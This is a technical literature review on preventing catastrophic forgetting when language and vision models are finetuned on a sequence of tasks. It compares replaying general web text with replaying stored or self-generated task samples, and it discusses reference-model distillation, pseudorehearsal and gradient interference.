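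Training on the new facts caused the collapse by pushing the model towards one set of answers, whatever the question. Nearly all the old facts shared this shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted it from the model's scores for each possible next token, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. There was no collapse when the new people's answers came from both sets.

They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. After the model learned facts about real products, its recall of old facts never recovered by itself. Removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix brought most of those facts back. The product facts came from the same collection of questions as EntityQA, which Chen and colleagues used in their second stage, so some of the forgetting they measured may also involve facts that the model still stores.

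This could explain why general text helps during later fact training. Ordinary prose has varied next tokens, so it may counteract the push towards one narrow set of answers. Chat and code already have varied outputs, so general text would have less to correct there. Random words fit this explanation less well, because they are just as varied but made forgetting worse. It may matter that the model only had to copy them from the prompt, which gives it no practice in recall. Palit and colleagues used no replay, so this explanation of the mixing results remains untested.

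### Later experiments

No later study appears to have repeated the test of whether mixing in general text protects newly learned facts better than no mixing. The closest work varies the later training in another way.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement in two formats or by using 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if all twenty were taught by repetition, and 46% if all twenty were taught with varied examples.

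In a second experiment, they taught the model one fact followed by ten others and varied the two stages separately. Varied examples for the ten later facts raised retention of the first by 37.6 points. Varied examples for the first fact changed its retention by −2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This agrees with Chen and colleagues that the make-up of later fact training matters a great deal. It also suggests teaching the later facts in more varied ways as an alternative to general text. O'Neill and colleagues caution that repetition also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so variety may not be the whole reason.

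Their results are harder to reconcile with the benefit of early random words, because varying the first fact made no difference. But they changed only its wording and added no unrelated material.

O'Neill and colleagues also found signs that the model still held the old facts. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. In the median case, the statement of that fact still kept 69% of the log-probability it had originally gained from training. The model's wrong answers usually gave the most recently learned fact, which resembles the push towards new answers that Palit and colleagues describe. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the old facts could be recovered.

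It is also unclear whether general text would protect facts over a long sequence. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a model 100 sets of facts in a row. One version of the test used random key-value pairs like those of Chen and colleagues. Averaged over three kinds of fact, ordinary finetuning with LoRA retained 1.2% of the facts at the end, and the best all-round method retained 34.9%. That method combined several protections, including replay of examples that the model generated itself. No combination retained more than 23.2% of the random pairs.

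Their main experiments did not include general text. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) studies replay in theory and on invented biographies, but it replays old biographies rather than general text. The longest test of whether general text protects new facts is still the three-stage one, which used only random key-value pairs.

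## How does general text compare with replaying old task samples?

Replaying stored samples of an old task probably protects it better than replaying general text, if the developer can keep those samples. The main known exception is when a model learns one set of facts after another, where replaying general text worked better than replaying 10% of the old facts. Both statements are tentative, because no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two kinds of replay under equal conditions.

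### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would train the same model on the same sequence of tasks four times: without replay, with general text, with old task samples, and with both. The last run is needed because the two kinds of data may protect different abilities. It should replay the same total amount of data as each of the single-source runs, so that a better result can't come merely from replaying more.

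A comparison of general text with old task samples should use the same number of tokens for each, as well as the same number of samples, because a web page cut at 562 tokens is much longer than a typical film review from SST-2. It should also use the same loss for both. If hidden-state matching were used only on the general text, the effect of the loss would be counted as an effect of the text.

The learning rate can change the result even more. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, a stance-detection task, without replay. At a rate of 0.0000001, the model gained 12.0 points on the new task and kept 97.0% of its initially correct answers on four other tasks. At 0.00001, it lost 2.1 points on the new task and kept only 32.9% of those answers, so almost any form of replay would look valuable by comparison.

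Each run then needs scores on the old tasks, the new task and general benchmarks. The new task is included because replay can help or hurt it. Kotha and Liang found that generic text improved learning on a new domain. But when Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical training questions with replay, the gain on the medical exam fell from 1.17 points to 0.98 with stored samples and to 0.49 with samples the model generated.

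Shi and colleagues show that this kind of control is practical. Their replay comparisons fixed the replay weight, the ratio of old to new data and the training schedule, and changed one ingredient at a time. But they measured general abilities and knowledge of new facts, not performance on tasks from earlier finetuning. Zhang and colleagues did not test replay of old task samples, and the main studies of task replay did not include general text.

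### The nearest direct test

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing the two in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*. They used LoRA to teach Mistral-7B-Instruct to report the sentiment of a text as a code, then checked whether it could still answer 23 older prompts that it had answered correctly before. Most of these prompts tested instruction following. One method combined next-token training on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a KL loss that kept the model's predictions on the new task's inputs close to the original model's. Other runs added samples of the old behaviour, drawn from a separate training set. The table shows average percentages over eight runs.

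| Added to training | Old answers kept | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 | 92.5 |
| Web text, plus KL loss on new-task inputs | 72.8 | 90.6 |
| Old samples, 2% | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Old samples, 5% | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Old samples, 10% | 98.4 | 93.7 |
| Old samples, 20% | 98.9 | 91.4 |

In the 2% run, the model trained on old samples only 42 times, alongside 2,048 new examples, yet kept more old answers than the model trained with web text. The gap between web text and 10% old samples is 25.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.8 to 34.3.

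This test favours web text in one respect. The original model could already give all the old answers, so it was a good reference model for them. The gap might be wider for a task that the model learned only in finetuning.

The test also puts web text at a disadvantage because it applied the KL loss to the new task's inputs rather than to the web pages. Shi and colleagues found that a KL loss on the new domain's own answers does little to preserve instruction following. A KL loss or hidden-state matching on the web pages might have closed some of the gap. The test has no combined run, and Qwen2.5-7B forgot so little without replay (it kept 99.3% of its old answers) that its results can't distinguish between the methods.

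Ma and colleagues also trained Mistral on three tasks in a row: classifying news by topic, classifying film reviews by sentiment, and extracting information into a structured format. Without replay, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 55.5% on news and from 95.3% to 78.1% on sentiment by the end. Replaying 10% old samples limited the declines to 82.0% to 81.3% on news and 93.8% to 92.2% on sentiment, reducing average forgetting from 21.9 points to 1.2. These figures come from two runs per method.

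The errors in this sequence differ from the collapse after COPA in the fifteen-task test. Of the 85 old-task errors that the unprotected models made at the end, 83 were valid labels in the right format, so a reminder of the format would not have been enough.

Two LoRA variants that restrict the direction of weight changes and use no old data protected earlier tasks unevenly. CLoRA kept sentiment at 91.4% but let news fall from 82.8% to 50.0%. OPLoRA did better on news, which fell from 85.9% to 74.2%, but sentiment fell from 93.0% to 70.3%. OPLoRA protects parts of the original weights, and it preserved them almost perfectly in these runs, but the model still got worse at tasks it had learned since. General Sample Replay also ties the model to its original state, so it could have the same problem.

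Replaying old samples has risks. When Mistral learned extraction directly, replay raised the share of exact old answers on the original test set from 72.8% to 94.6%. But on two independent sets of old prompts, replay lowered the share from 97.9% to 75.2%. A narrow set of old samples can apparently cause damage where finetuning alone does little.

### Small buffers on long sequences

In 2022, Scialom and colleagues showed that keeping 1% of the data from earlier tasks preserved a language model's abilities through a sequence of new tasks. Guo and colleagues describe this method in their survey. More recent work tests similar amounts on the fifteen datasets that Zhang and colleagues used.

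Hazard and colleagues trained T5 on 1,000 examples per task and kept 2% of them, or 300 samples for the whole sequence. Replaying random samples gave a final average accuracy of 69.1%. When they instead kept the samples to which the model gave the lowest average log-probability per token, accuracy rose to 72.1%. It reached 75.1% when they also used a running average of the LoRA weights for the final predictions. Multi-task training scored 76.3%.

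Buffer size mattered less than replay frequency. With samples chosen at random after each task, accuracy was 71.5% with 150 stored samples (ten per task) and 73.0% with 1,500. With 300 stored samples, accuracy fell from 73.4% when training used one old sample for every two new ones to 66.6% when it used one for every sixteen.

These results also make General Sample Replay's advantage over O-LoRA weaker evidence that it beats task replay. Random replay did as well as O-LoRA, which scored 68.8% in this comparison.

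In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also kept 2% of each task, but used Qwen3-0.6B. Simply mixing in the old samples raised final accuracy from 36.0% to 65.1%. Their method, FOREVER, times replay by how far the weights have moved. One "day" is the total movement over the first 24 updates on a task, and old samples are replayed after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 such days. During replay, the method also penalises the distance between the current weights and those from the end of the previous task. FOREVER reached 69.4%, compared with 77.8% for multi-task training.

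Their figures let us separate learning from forgetting, as in the fifteen-task test. Mixing in old samples cut average forgetting from 17.5 points to 11.4, which accounts for only about 6 of the 29 points gained in AP. The other 23 came from higher accuracy just after learning each task, which rose from about 52% to 76%. FOREVER's further gain over simple mixing came entirely from reducing forgetting to 5.0 points. So with task replay too, a rise in AP is weak evidence that earlier tasks were protected.

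The table compares these results with those for general text. The last column shows how much of the gap between no replay and multi-task training each method closed.

| Replay | Model and training | No replay | With replay | Multi-task | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random old samples (Hazard and colleagues) | T5, LoRA | 4.2 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 90% |
| Surprising old samples, averaged weights (Hazard and colleagues) | T5, LoRA | 4.2 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 98% |
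| Old samples, simple mixing (Feng and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B, LoRA | 36.0 | 65.1 | 77.8 | 70% |
| Old samples, FOREVER (Feng and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B, LoRA | 36.0 | 69.4 | 77.8 | 80% |
| General text, next-token loss (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 37.5 | 39.3 | 81.0 | 4% |
| General text, TM loss (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 37.5 | 74.5 | 81.0 | 85% |
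| General text, next-token loss (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 73.4 | 75.5 | 80.3 | 31% |

It would be a mistake to rank the methods by this table. The models differ in size by more than a factor of ten, and the small ones trained on 1,000 examples per task while Llama trained on up to 14,000. The task orders and the weighting of the tasks in the average differ too. The clearest warning is in the column without replay, where LoRA scores range from 4.2% to 73.4%. A method has much less forgetting to prevent in the last row than in the first. (The 4.2% and 76.3% also come from an earlier paper, not from new runs by Hazard and colleagues.)

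With ordinary next-token loss, replaying old samples closed most of the gap, while replaying general text closed little of it. General text did well only with hidden-state matching. This difference is large enough to take seriously, and it is what we would expect if old samples teach the model something about the old tasks and general text mostly limits how much the model changes.

Replaying a small buffer of old samples has limits. Feng and colleagues also used fifteen tasks that require written answers, on which FOREVER scored 42.1%, compared with 48.2% for multi-task training. When they shuffled these with the other fifteen tasks into one sequence, FOREVER scored 27.9%, half the average of its scores on the two shorter sequences. In a separate test on the written tasks, keeping 50% of the old data instead of 2% raised accuracy from 42.5% to 46.4%.

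### Earlier training texts and a reasoning model

A small amount of old material can also protect a skill when the later training is unrelated to that skill. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. One model was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems.

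After 60 further updates on everyday instructions, the model with the repeated solutions had lost 13.1 points more than the other model. This extra loss shrank to 1.1 points when its original solutions made up 6.25% of each batch, or two in a batch of 32. Zhang and colleagues used the same share of general text in batch insertion.

The later training that caused the damage used general data, human-written instructions on many subjects. But general data in the right format may work much better. In a harsher test, instruction training cut the accuracy of the model with repeated solutions to 59.3%. Sheikh then trained that model for twenty updates on the base model's answers to chat prompts from non-mathematical sources, with the reasoning shown before the answer. This closed 98% of the gap to the other model, as did five updates on new mathematics solutions.

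So the model had stopped reasoning properly but still had the ability, which is another case of spurious forgetting. The chat answers repaired the damage afterwards, but Sheikh did not test whether mixing them in earlier would have prevented it. The base model could solve 94.7% of the problems before any of this training, so we can infer little from this result about a task that the base model never knew.

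In the fifteen-task test, Zhang and colleagues made 15 passes over each task's data. In the reasoning experiments, repeating the same texts made a skill fragile, but a third model, which saw a fresh solution each time it returned to a problem, was not harmed. If repetition has the same effect on topic labels and review grades, fewer passes might have left less forgetting for general text to prevent.

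### What a replay set covers

Samples from old tasks mainly protect the abilities they cover, and samples from several tasks also cover abilities that other tasks use. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on C-STANCE and measured accuracy on four tasks they never replayed: two sets of commonsense questions, one of science questions and one of arithmetic problems. The table gives averages over five runs, in percentage points.

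| Replayed during training | Change on the four other tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.34 |
| One task | −3.99 |
| Four tasks, stored samples | +0.86 |
| Four tasks, samples generated by the model | +1.07 |

The new task improved by 27.7 to 27.9 points in every case. The four replayed tasks were exam questions, school mathematics, everyday situations and reading comprehension, a mixture broad enough to be close to general replay in question-and-answer form. In further runs on medical questions with three sizes of model, replaying all four tasks kept 3.0 to 4.4 points more of the initially correct answers on unreplayed tasks than replaying the better of two halves of the set.

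A developer may not need to replay samples from every earlier task. With the 4-billion-parameter model, replaying two of the four tasks, chosen with the new task in mind, preserved almost as much performance as replaying all four, and 2.75 points more than replaying two chosen at random. This advantage did not appear in the smaller models.

Qwen had all of these abilities before the experiment, so the results support the weak claim but don't settle the strong one. They suggest that a company with only one old task to replay can't count on replaying it to preserve much else, and that adding general data would make sense.

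Limited task replay can fail even on the task it is meant to protect. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The model first learned to put a bowl on a stove, and succeeded in 43 of 50 trials in one run and 39 of 50 in another. It then learned to put the bowl on a cabinet while replaying 100 stored frames from the stove task. Afterwards, when given the stove instruction, it put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 of 50 trials in one run and 49 of 50 in the other. Doubling the number of replayed frames per update did not solve the problem.

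The researchers attribute this to the buffer's limited coverage. Two models can behave identically on everything in the training mix but differ when the old instruction comes with a scene that is not in the buffer. Both have the same training loss, however often the buffer is replayed, so the loss doesn't favour the model that still obeys the old instruction. The model has to generalise from the stored frames to the missing ones, which it did poorly in this experiment. Its outputs under the old instruction changed 22 times as much on frames outside the buffer as on stored frames in one run, and 68 times as much in the other.

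The argument applies even more strongly to general text, which contains no old instructions paired with inputs. General text could still work, because a model can generalise well beyond its replay data. For example, replaying twenty key-value pairs restored a model's recall of hundreds of others. Generalisation is probably easier when the model has only lost the habit of answering in a certain way than when it controls a robot arm. The right movement depends on the details of each scene, and 100 frames from a few demonstrations show little of that variety.

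### What does it cost to keep old samples?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a set of old task samples could have been smaller than the set of general texts, although they present general text as a way to avoid the laborious collection of a growing set of task samples. Their fifteen training sets contain 55,650 examples, so 1% is about 557 samples, compared with 1,000 general texts. Twenty samples per task, as in the studies with 2% buffers, would be 300.

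The difference in storage is larger than the difference in these counts. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 557 samples of the maximum length take up just over a megabyte. The hidden states that General Sample Replay stores take up to 4.6 GB, though neither amount is difficult to store.

Replay also takes training time. Replaying the thousand general texts with each of the fifteen tasks adds 15,000 examples, or 27%, to one pass through the sequence. A 1% buffer of old task samples starts empty and grows with each task, adding about 3,600 examples, or 6%, over the same sequence. The buffer would outgrow the fixed set only after the developer trained on more than 100,000 task examples in total, and the developer could cap it long before it added too much training time.

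Choosing the old task samples also takes little work. In the experiments with T5, picking them at random after each task gave results within about 1.5 points of picking the most surprising ones, at every buffer size.

Access is a better reason to use general text. Many developers start from a model that somebody else finetuned, and they never had the data. Fully open models are an exception. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes adding Welsh and other skills to Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights whose training data is public. The training mix included 15,000 conversations from the model's original instruction data and about 10,000 answers and reasoning traces that the model had generated itself. Scores on instruction following and school mathematics held steady or rose slightly, but there was no run of the same size without replay, so we can't tell how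 much the replay contributed.

A company may be unable to replay old samples for privacy reasons, even if it collected them itself. It may have to delete customer emails or medical records after a set time, in which case it can't keep them in a buffer through years of finetuning. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) lists privacy, the work of curating a buffer and the need for retention policies among the practical limits on replay. It also notes that a model can generate substitute samples, which avoids storing the raw text but may introduce errors.

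The remaining advantage of general text is that it needs less upkeep, which matters most to an organisation with many teams and many tasks. Somebody has to record where each old task sample came from, check that its labels are still correct and remove it when permission ends. A fixed set of public web pages needs almost none of this work.

A company that can keep about twenty reviews from an old task has little reason to rely on web pages alone. It could replay both, using the reviews to protect the old task and general text to protect everything else. If it can't keep the reviews, it could write a few examples in the same format, with the same five labels. The evidence on spurious forgetting suggests that this might recover much of the loss, but nobody has compared it with replaying general text.

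## What if the model that learned the old tasks labels the general text?

A copy of the model frozen just before each new task has already learned the earlier tasks, so it may be a better reference model than the base model. Tests on image models give this some support, but the two most direct comparisons have conflicting results. No published experiment appears to test this approach with a fixed set of general text on a long sequence of language tasks.

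Zhang and colleagues compute their targets once, from the base model. The company could instead update the targets after each task. After training on reviews, it would run the resulting model over the same thousand web pages and store its hidden states as the targets for topic labelling. Before training on inference, it would run the pages through the model again and overwrite the old targets. Each update takes one pass over the pages, and the storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. The two methods are the same for the first task, because the model is still the base model.

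### What each reference preserves

Finetuning on reviews also changes a model's outputs on other text. Suppose a web page describes a hotel, and the base model gives "excellent" a 2% chance of being the next word, while the review-trained model gives it 5%. Replay pushes the 5% back towards 2% if the base model labels the page, but holds it at 5% if the review-trained model does. Holding it there can help preserve the model's ability to grade reviews, even if the page isn't a restaurant review, but only if the page's predictions depend on some of the weights used for grading.

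Even if the web pages contain nothing useful for the review task, updating the reference model stops the loss on those pages from pulling the model away from that task. This pull may explain why a heavily weighted TM loss increased forgetting under LoRA in the fifteen-task test.

| | Base model as reference | Model just before the new task as reference |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Replay holds them near their original state | Replay holds them near their latest state, including any damage so far |
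| Earlier tasks | The targets contain nothing about them | The targets may contain traces of them |
| Changes that earlier tasks made on general text | Replay works against them | Replay preserves them |
| Errors | Each task starts with the same targets | Errors in one task's targets can pass to the next |

The last row matters most in a long sequence of tasks. Suppose the model keeps 98% of what it has left from the first task each time it learns another. After fourteen more tasks, it has about 75% left (0.98^14 ≈ 0.75). A renewed reference can't restore what the model lost earlier, since the reference has lost it too. The base model doesn't drift, but it hasn't learned the first task.

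### Random inputs, new inputs and outside images

Robins proposed an early form of this idea, pseudorehearsal, in 1995. As *Continuous learning of spiking networks trained with local rules* (2021) describes it, the trained network labels random noise patterns, then learns the labelled noise together with the new data. This partly prevented forgetting. However, the same paper cites later work in which the method fails for deep image networks because noise is structured so differently from real images. So the inputs needn't come from the old task, but they probably have to resemble real inputs closely enough to engage what the network has learned.

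Xia, Tong and colleagues, in *Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning*, search for artificial input vectors instead of using random inputs. They look for vectors on which a language model's predictions differ most from a frozen reference model's, then train the model to match the reference on those vectors. They tested the method on two finetuning datasets and six general benchmarks, so their results concern general abilities rather than earlier tasks in a sequence.

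In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) ran the old network on the new task's images before training and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old classes. They then trained the network to predict the new labels while keeping its probabilities for the old classes close to the recorded ones. The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after a network trained on ImageNet learned another task. Accuracy was about 57% before the new training.

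| New task | Ordinary finetuning | With the old network's outputs | Training on both tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 53.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| Bird species | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

The old network's outputs closed at least 80% of the gap between ordinary finetuning and joint training with scenes and birds, but only 28% with digits. Li and Hoiem had expected this, because handwritten digits are unrelated to the objects in ImageNet. The old network can distinguish dog breeds, but its outputs on a picture of a 7 contain little of that information. Restaurant reviews and web pages are probably more alike than dogs and digits, since both are ordinary prose, but the web pages lack the review task's answer format.

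In this older work, the closest counterpart to general text is images from outside the task data. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) taught a network the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, in ten groups of ten. At each stage they drew unlabelled images from two large collections, after removing the classes that appear in the test. They used the previous model's outputs on these images as training targets for the old classes. Average forgetting fell from 12.1 points to 7.7, and average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.1%.

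The network also trained on 2,000 stored images from earlier groups, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of outside data. The result also depended on other reference models. Forgetting was 14.7 points when the previous model was the only reference. Adding a second reference model that had learned only the current classes cut this to 10.7, and adding a combination of the two cut it to 7.7. The previous model was not trained on the new classes, so using it alone hinders the network from learning them.

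Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the outside images. Random images reduced forgetting from 12.1 points to 9.0, while choosing the same number of images that the previous model most confidently assigned to an old class reduced it to 7.8. But random images gave higher overall accuracy (67.6% compared with 66.0%), and a mixture with 70% random images gave the best results. A renewed reference therefore seems to protect old classes best on images that look like them, which a truly general set contains only by chance.

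### Vision-language models

Outside language, the tests most similar to General Sample Replay use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and choosing the closest match. This lets it attempt tasks it has never trained on, but finetuning tends to damage this general ability.

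Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, finetuned CLIP on eleven image tasks in a row, from aircraft models to types of scene. During each task, they also showed it images from a fixed set of 100,000 ImageNet photographs. CLIP's similarity scores between each photograph and a long list of texts form a probability distribution, and the loss penalises any difference from the reference model's distribution. A second term does the same for the scores between each text and a batch of images.

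Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Select and Distill*, used eight image tasks and matched the image features directly. Both groups compared using the base model as the reference with using the previous model. The table gives their results in percentages and percentage points.

| Reference model | Zheng: accuracy on tasks not yet learned | Zheng: final accuracy | Yu: loss on tasks not yet learned | Yu: forgetting | Yu: final accuracy |
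|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 77.3 | 24.8 | 11.0 | 76.2 |
| Base model | 56.8 | 83.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 81.4 |
| Previous model | 53.9 | 80.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 83.6 |
| Both | | | 1.6 | 1.7 | 84.5 |

The results of Yu and colleagues match the theory. Using the previous model as the reference causes half as much forgetting as using the base model, but protects general ability slightly less well. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the base model is the better reference on both measures. They think that updating the reference after each task amplifies the drift from one task to the next, and that the base model's undamaged features also help CLIP with the tasks it is learning.

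The setups differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the conflict. Zheng and colleagues used more tasks, which gives errors more chances to build up. They also included three broad datasets that Yu and colleagues left out. CLIP scores between 65% and 88% on these before any finetuning, so the base model is already a good reference for them. The losses differ too, Yu and colleagues kept CLIP's text encoder frozen, and each comparison uses only one task order. Given this conflict, a renewed reference may not improve General Sample Replay.

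Using the base model as the reference did protect a task it had never learned. Aircraft recognition comes first in the eleven-task sequence. CLIP scores 24.3% on it before finetuning and 62.0% after finetuning on aircraft alone. At the end of the sequence, accuracy was 31.0% without a reference and 43.3% with the base model as the reference, so roughly half of the improvement remained after ten later tasks, instead of about a fifth. This is some of the best evidence from any field that general data can protect an earlier task without stored samples, even when the reference model hasn't learned that task.

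Zheng and colleagues also varied the replayed images, always with the base model as reference. Final accuracy was 80.8% with 1,000 photographs, 83.0% with 100,000 and 83.2% with a million. The 1,000 photographs, a fixed set as small as the one in General Sample Replay, gave about 60% of the gain over no reference. Variety also mattered, as photographs from a single class gave 80.5%, compared with 83.0% for all thousand classes. But even one class gave more than half of the gain, which means much of the benefit doesn't depend on covering many subjects.

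#### Choosing between the two references

Yu and colleagues combine the references image by image. They finetuned CLIP on aircraft and measured how far its features had moved from the base model's on different kinds of image. The average distance was 1.059 on aircraft but only 0.067 to 0.170 on the seven other datasets. A large distance therefore suggests that an image resembles something from an earlier task. Their loss is

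η × (distance from the previous model) + (1 − η) × (distance from the base model),

where η lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the distance between the two references. On an image of a plane, CLIP mainly imitates the previous model, and on an image of a meal it mainly imitates the base model. With this loss, forgetting averaged 1.2 points over eight task orders, compared with 12.0 for ordinary finetuning.

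The traces are faint. On images unrelated to aircraft, the two references differ by about a tenth as much as on aircraft images, so renewing the reference changes the targets only slightly. ImageNet contains planes, and the 25 images with the highest η after aircraft training closely resembled those in the aircraft task. Yu and colleagues warn that the method may fail when nothing in the reference set resembles an earlier task, such as one that used medical images.

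A developer could select text in the same way, by running both models over a large pool of web pages and keeping the pages on which they differ most. For the company, these would probably include restaurant reviews, whereas a thousand random pages may contain none. This might work well, but it would make the method much more like task replay.

In *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) train CLIP to match the previous model's outputs on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator prompted with class names from ImageNet and earlier tasks. They point out that the previous model has already forgotten some of the older tasks, so the new model copies its mistakes. To stop these errors from building up, they add a second loss that trains CLIP to match each generated image with its prompt, which doesn't depend on the previous model.

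General text doesn't include correct answers for the earlier tasks, so training on the real words of a web page can't fix a model that grades reviews wrongly.

*Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025) uses the original CLIP as the reference on 1,000 ImageNet items to preserve general knowledge, and separately protects earlier tasks by restricting the directions in which the weights can change.

### Text that the model writes itself

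If the model still knows the old tasks before it learns a new one, it could also write the replay data. Marek and colleagues trained a language model with two million weights on a sequence of toy tasks: adding three-digit numbers, then reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). An addition problem looks like "add 3 4 7 | 5 8 9 = 0 9 3 6". Without replay, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. Replaying samples from a frozen copy of the model, made before each new task, stopped this forgetting.

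The toy model had learned only short problems of this kind, so the text it produced was more of them, with answers. Training on that text is therefore not general replay. The model practises addition while it learns to sort, and gets nearly all the benefit of task replay as long as the generated answers are right.

A large model finetuned on reviews might not behave this way. Llama's unprompted samples resembled web pages despite its instruction tuning. Marek and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models usually train only on the answers, not the prompts, so they may be unable to write new prompts. Similarly, the company's model could have learned to grade reviews without learning to write them. Marek and colleagues also describe starting each sample with an identifier unique to its dataset, to control which kind of text the model produces. A developer who relies on identifiers has to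 plan for them during the original training. It isn't clear whether the toy sequence used them.

For large models, the usual solution is to give the generator some information about the old task. Cho and colleagues keep the task's name, a description of the task and its format, and optionally a few examples. The model from before the update then writes new questions and answers. In the medical test where replay replaced some of the new examples, they kept the questions and had the model write only the answers. The worst drop on any unreplayed task shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, compared with 0.88 for stored samples. These figures are averages of two runs, and the model learned only one new task rather than a long sequence.

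*Self-Evolving Pseudo-Rehearsal for Catastrophic Forgetting with Task Similarity in LLMs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces SERS, a method that generates inputs and labels in separate steps. SERS uses masking and templates to produce varied inputs that resemble the old task. It then labels them by blending the outputs of the base and finetuned models, to keep the labels from becoming too specialised. This resembles the pair of references used by Yu and colleagues, but SERS applies it to inputs designed to look like old task data. SERS reduced forgetting by more than two points relative to strong earlier methods that also generate their replay data.

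A developer can also keep the old prompts and discard only the answers. *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) takes this approach, which suits a developer who is allowed to keep customers' questions but not the replies. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines old prompts with a renewed reference. Its model learns one domain after another from expert models. At each stage, it also practises on prompts from the earlier domains, with the model from the previous stage as its teacher.

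Across 14 benchmarks, this method closed most of the gap between learning from the experts in sequence without replay and learning from all of them together. When each earlier domain had a fixed share of the replay, the method did about as well as one that keeps a copy of the model from every stage. So errors in a renewed reference model need not ruin training on a sequence of language domains, at least when the model trains on prompts from those domains.

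### The missing experiment

That result is the closest to a test of a renewed reference with fixed general text over many language tasks. The most important difference is that it used prompts from the old domains, which draw out what the previous model learned there, while web pages may not.

The TM loss would be a poor choice for the missing experiment, because it tolerates small changes and would therefore discard most of the faint traces of earlier tasks. For example, if training on reviews moved an activation on a web page from one value in the normal range to another, the renewed target would be the same as the base model's unless the thresholds also moved a long way. L2 loss or KL loss would preserve the difference. The tolerance helped slightly with a fixed reference, but it could remove most of the benefit of renewing the reference.

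A useful experiment would repeat the fifteen-task sequence with the same thousand texts and an L2 loss, varying only whether the reference is the base model, the previous model, or both. It should track the first few tasks separately, since errors on them have the longest time to build up. Using both references looks the most promising, given the results of Yu and colleagues. It would also need little storage, since two sets of hidden states for the thousand texts take up at most 9.2 GB.

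## Why would unrelated text protect a task, and when does it fail?

General text can protect an old task when both depend on some of the same directions in the model's weights. This protection is most likely when later training has blocked access to what the model learned without erasing it, because that kind of damage tends to affect many abilities at once. General text can also raise the final average score across tasks by helping the model learn each new task, without changing how much it forgets. Blocked access best explains the existing results, although no study appears to have both replayed general text and measured this damage inside the model.

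### When training on one task harms another

The gradient of a task's loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step against the gradient. Call the gradients g_old for an old task and g_new for the new one. If the step has size η, the loss on the old task changes by about

−η × (g_old · g_new),

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the step improves both tasks. If it is negative, the gradients oppose each other and the step makes the old task worse.

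*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) uses this condition to explain when forgetting occurred in its experiments. The gradients opposed each other when training moved from one pair of digits or one group of airlines to another, but mostly didn't when the data was split by time.

General replay adds a gradient from the text, g_text, with the replay weight λ. The loss on the old task now changes by about

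−η × (g_old · g_new + λ × g_old · g_text).

Replay helps if g_old · g_text is positive. For example, if g_old · g_new is −2 and g_old · g_text is 0.5, replay removes a quarter of the harm to the old task with λ = 1 and all of it with λ = 4. The text doesn't have to mention the old task, as long as training on it changes the weights in some of the same ways as training on the old task would.

Chen and colleagues derive a similar condition for a mix in which general text takes some of the weight from the new data. In this mix, even text unrelated to the old task reduces the harm from each step, because it dilutes the new data. But this part of the benefit comes mostly from slower training, since the model then needs more steps to learn the new task.

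They also use gradients to explain why mixing in other data can help while the model is still learning the facts it needs to keep. The extra data may move the weights to a place where the old and new gradients oppose each other less. They expect this to work best with data unrelated to either task, which fits their finding that random words help. That expectation fits less well with their results on real facts followed by chat, code or mathematics, where general text mixed in early did better than random words.

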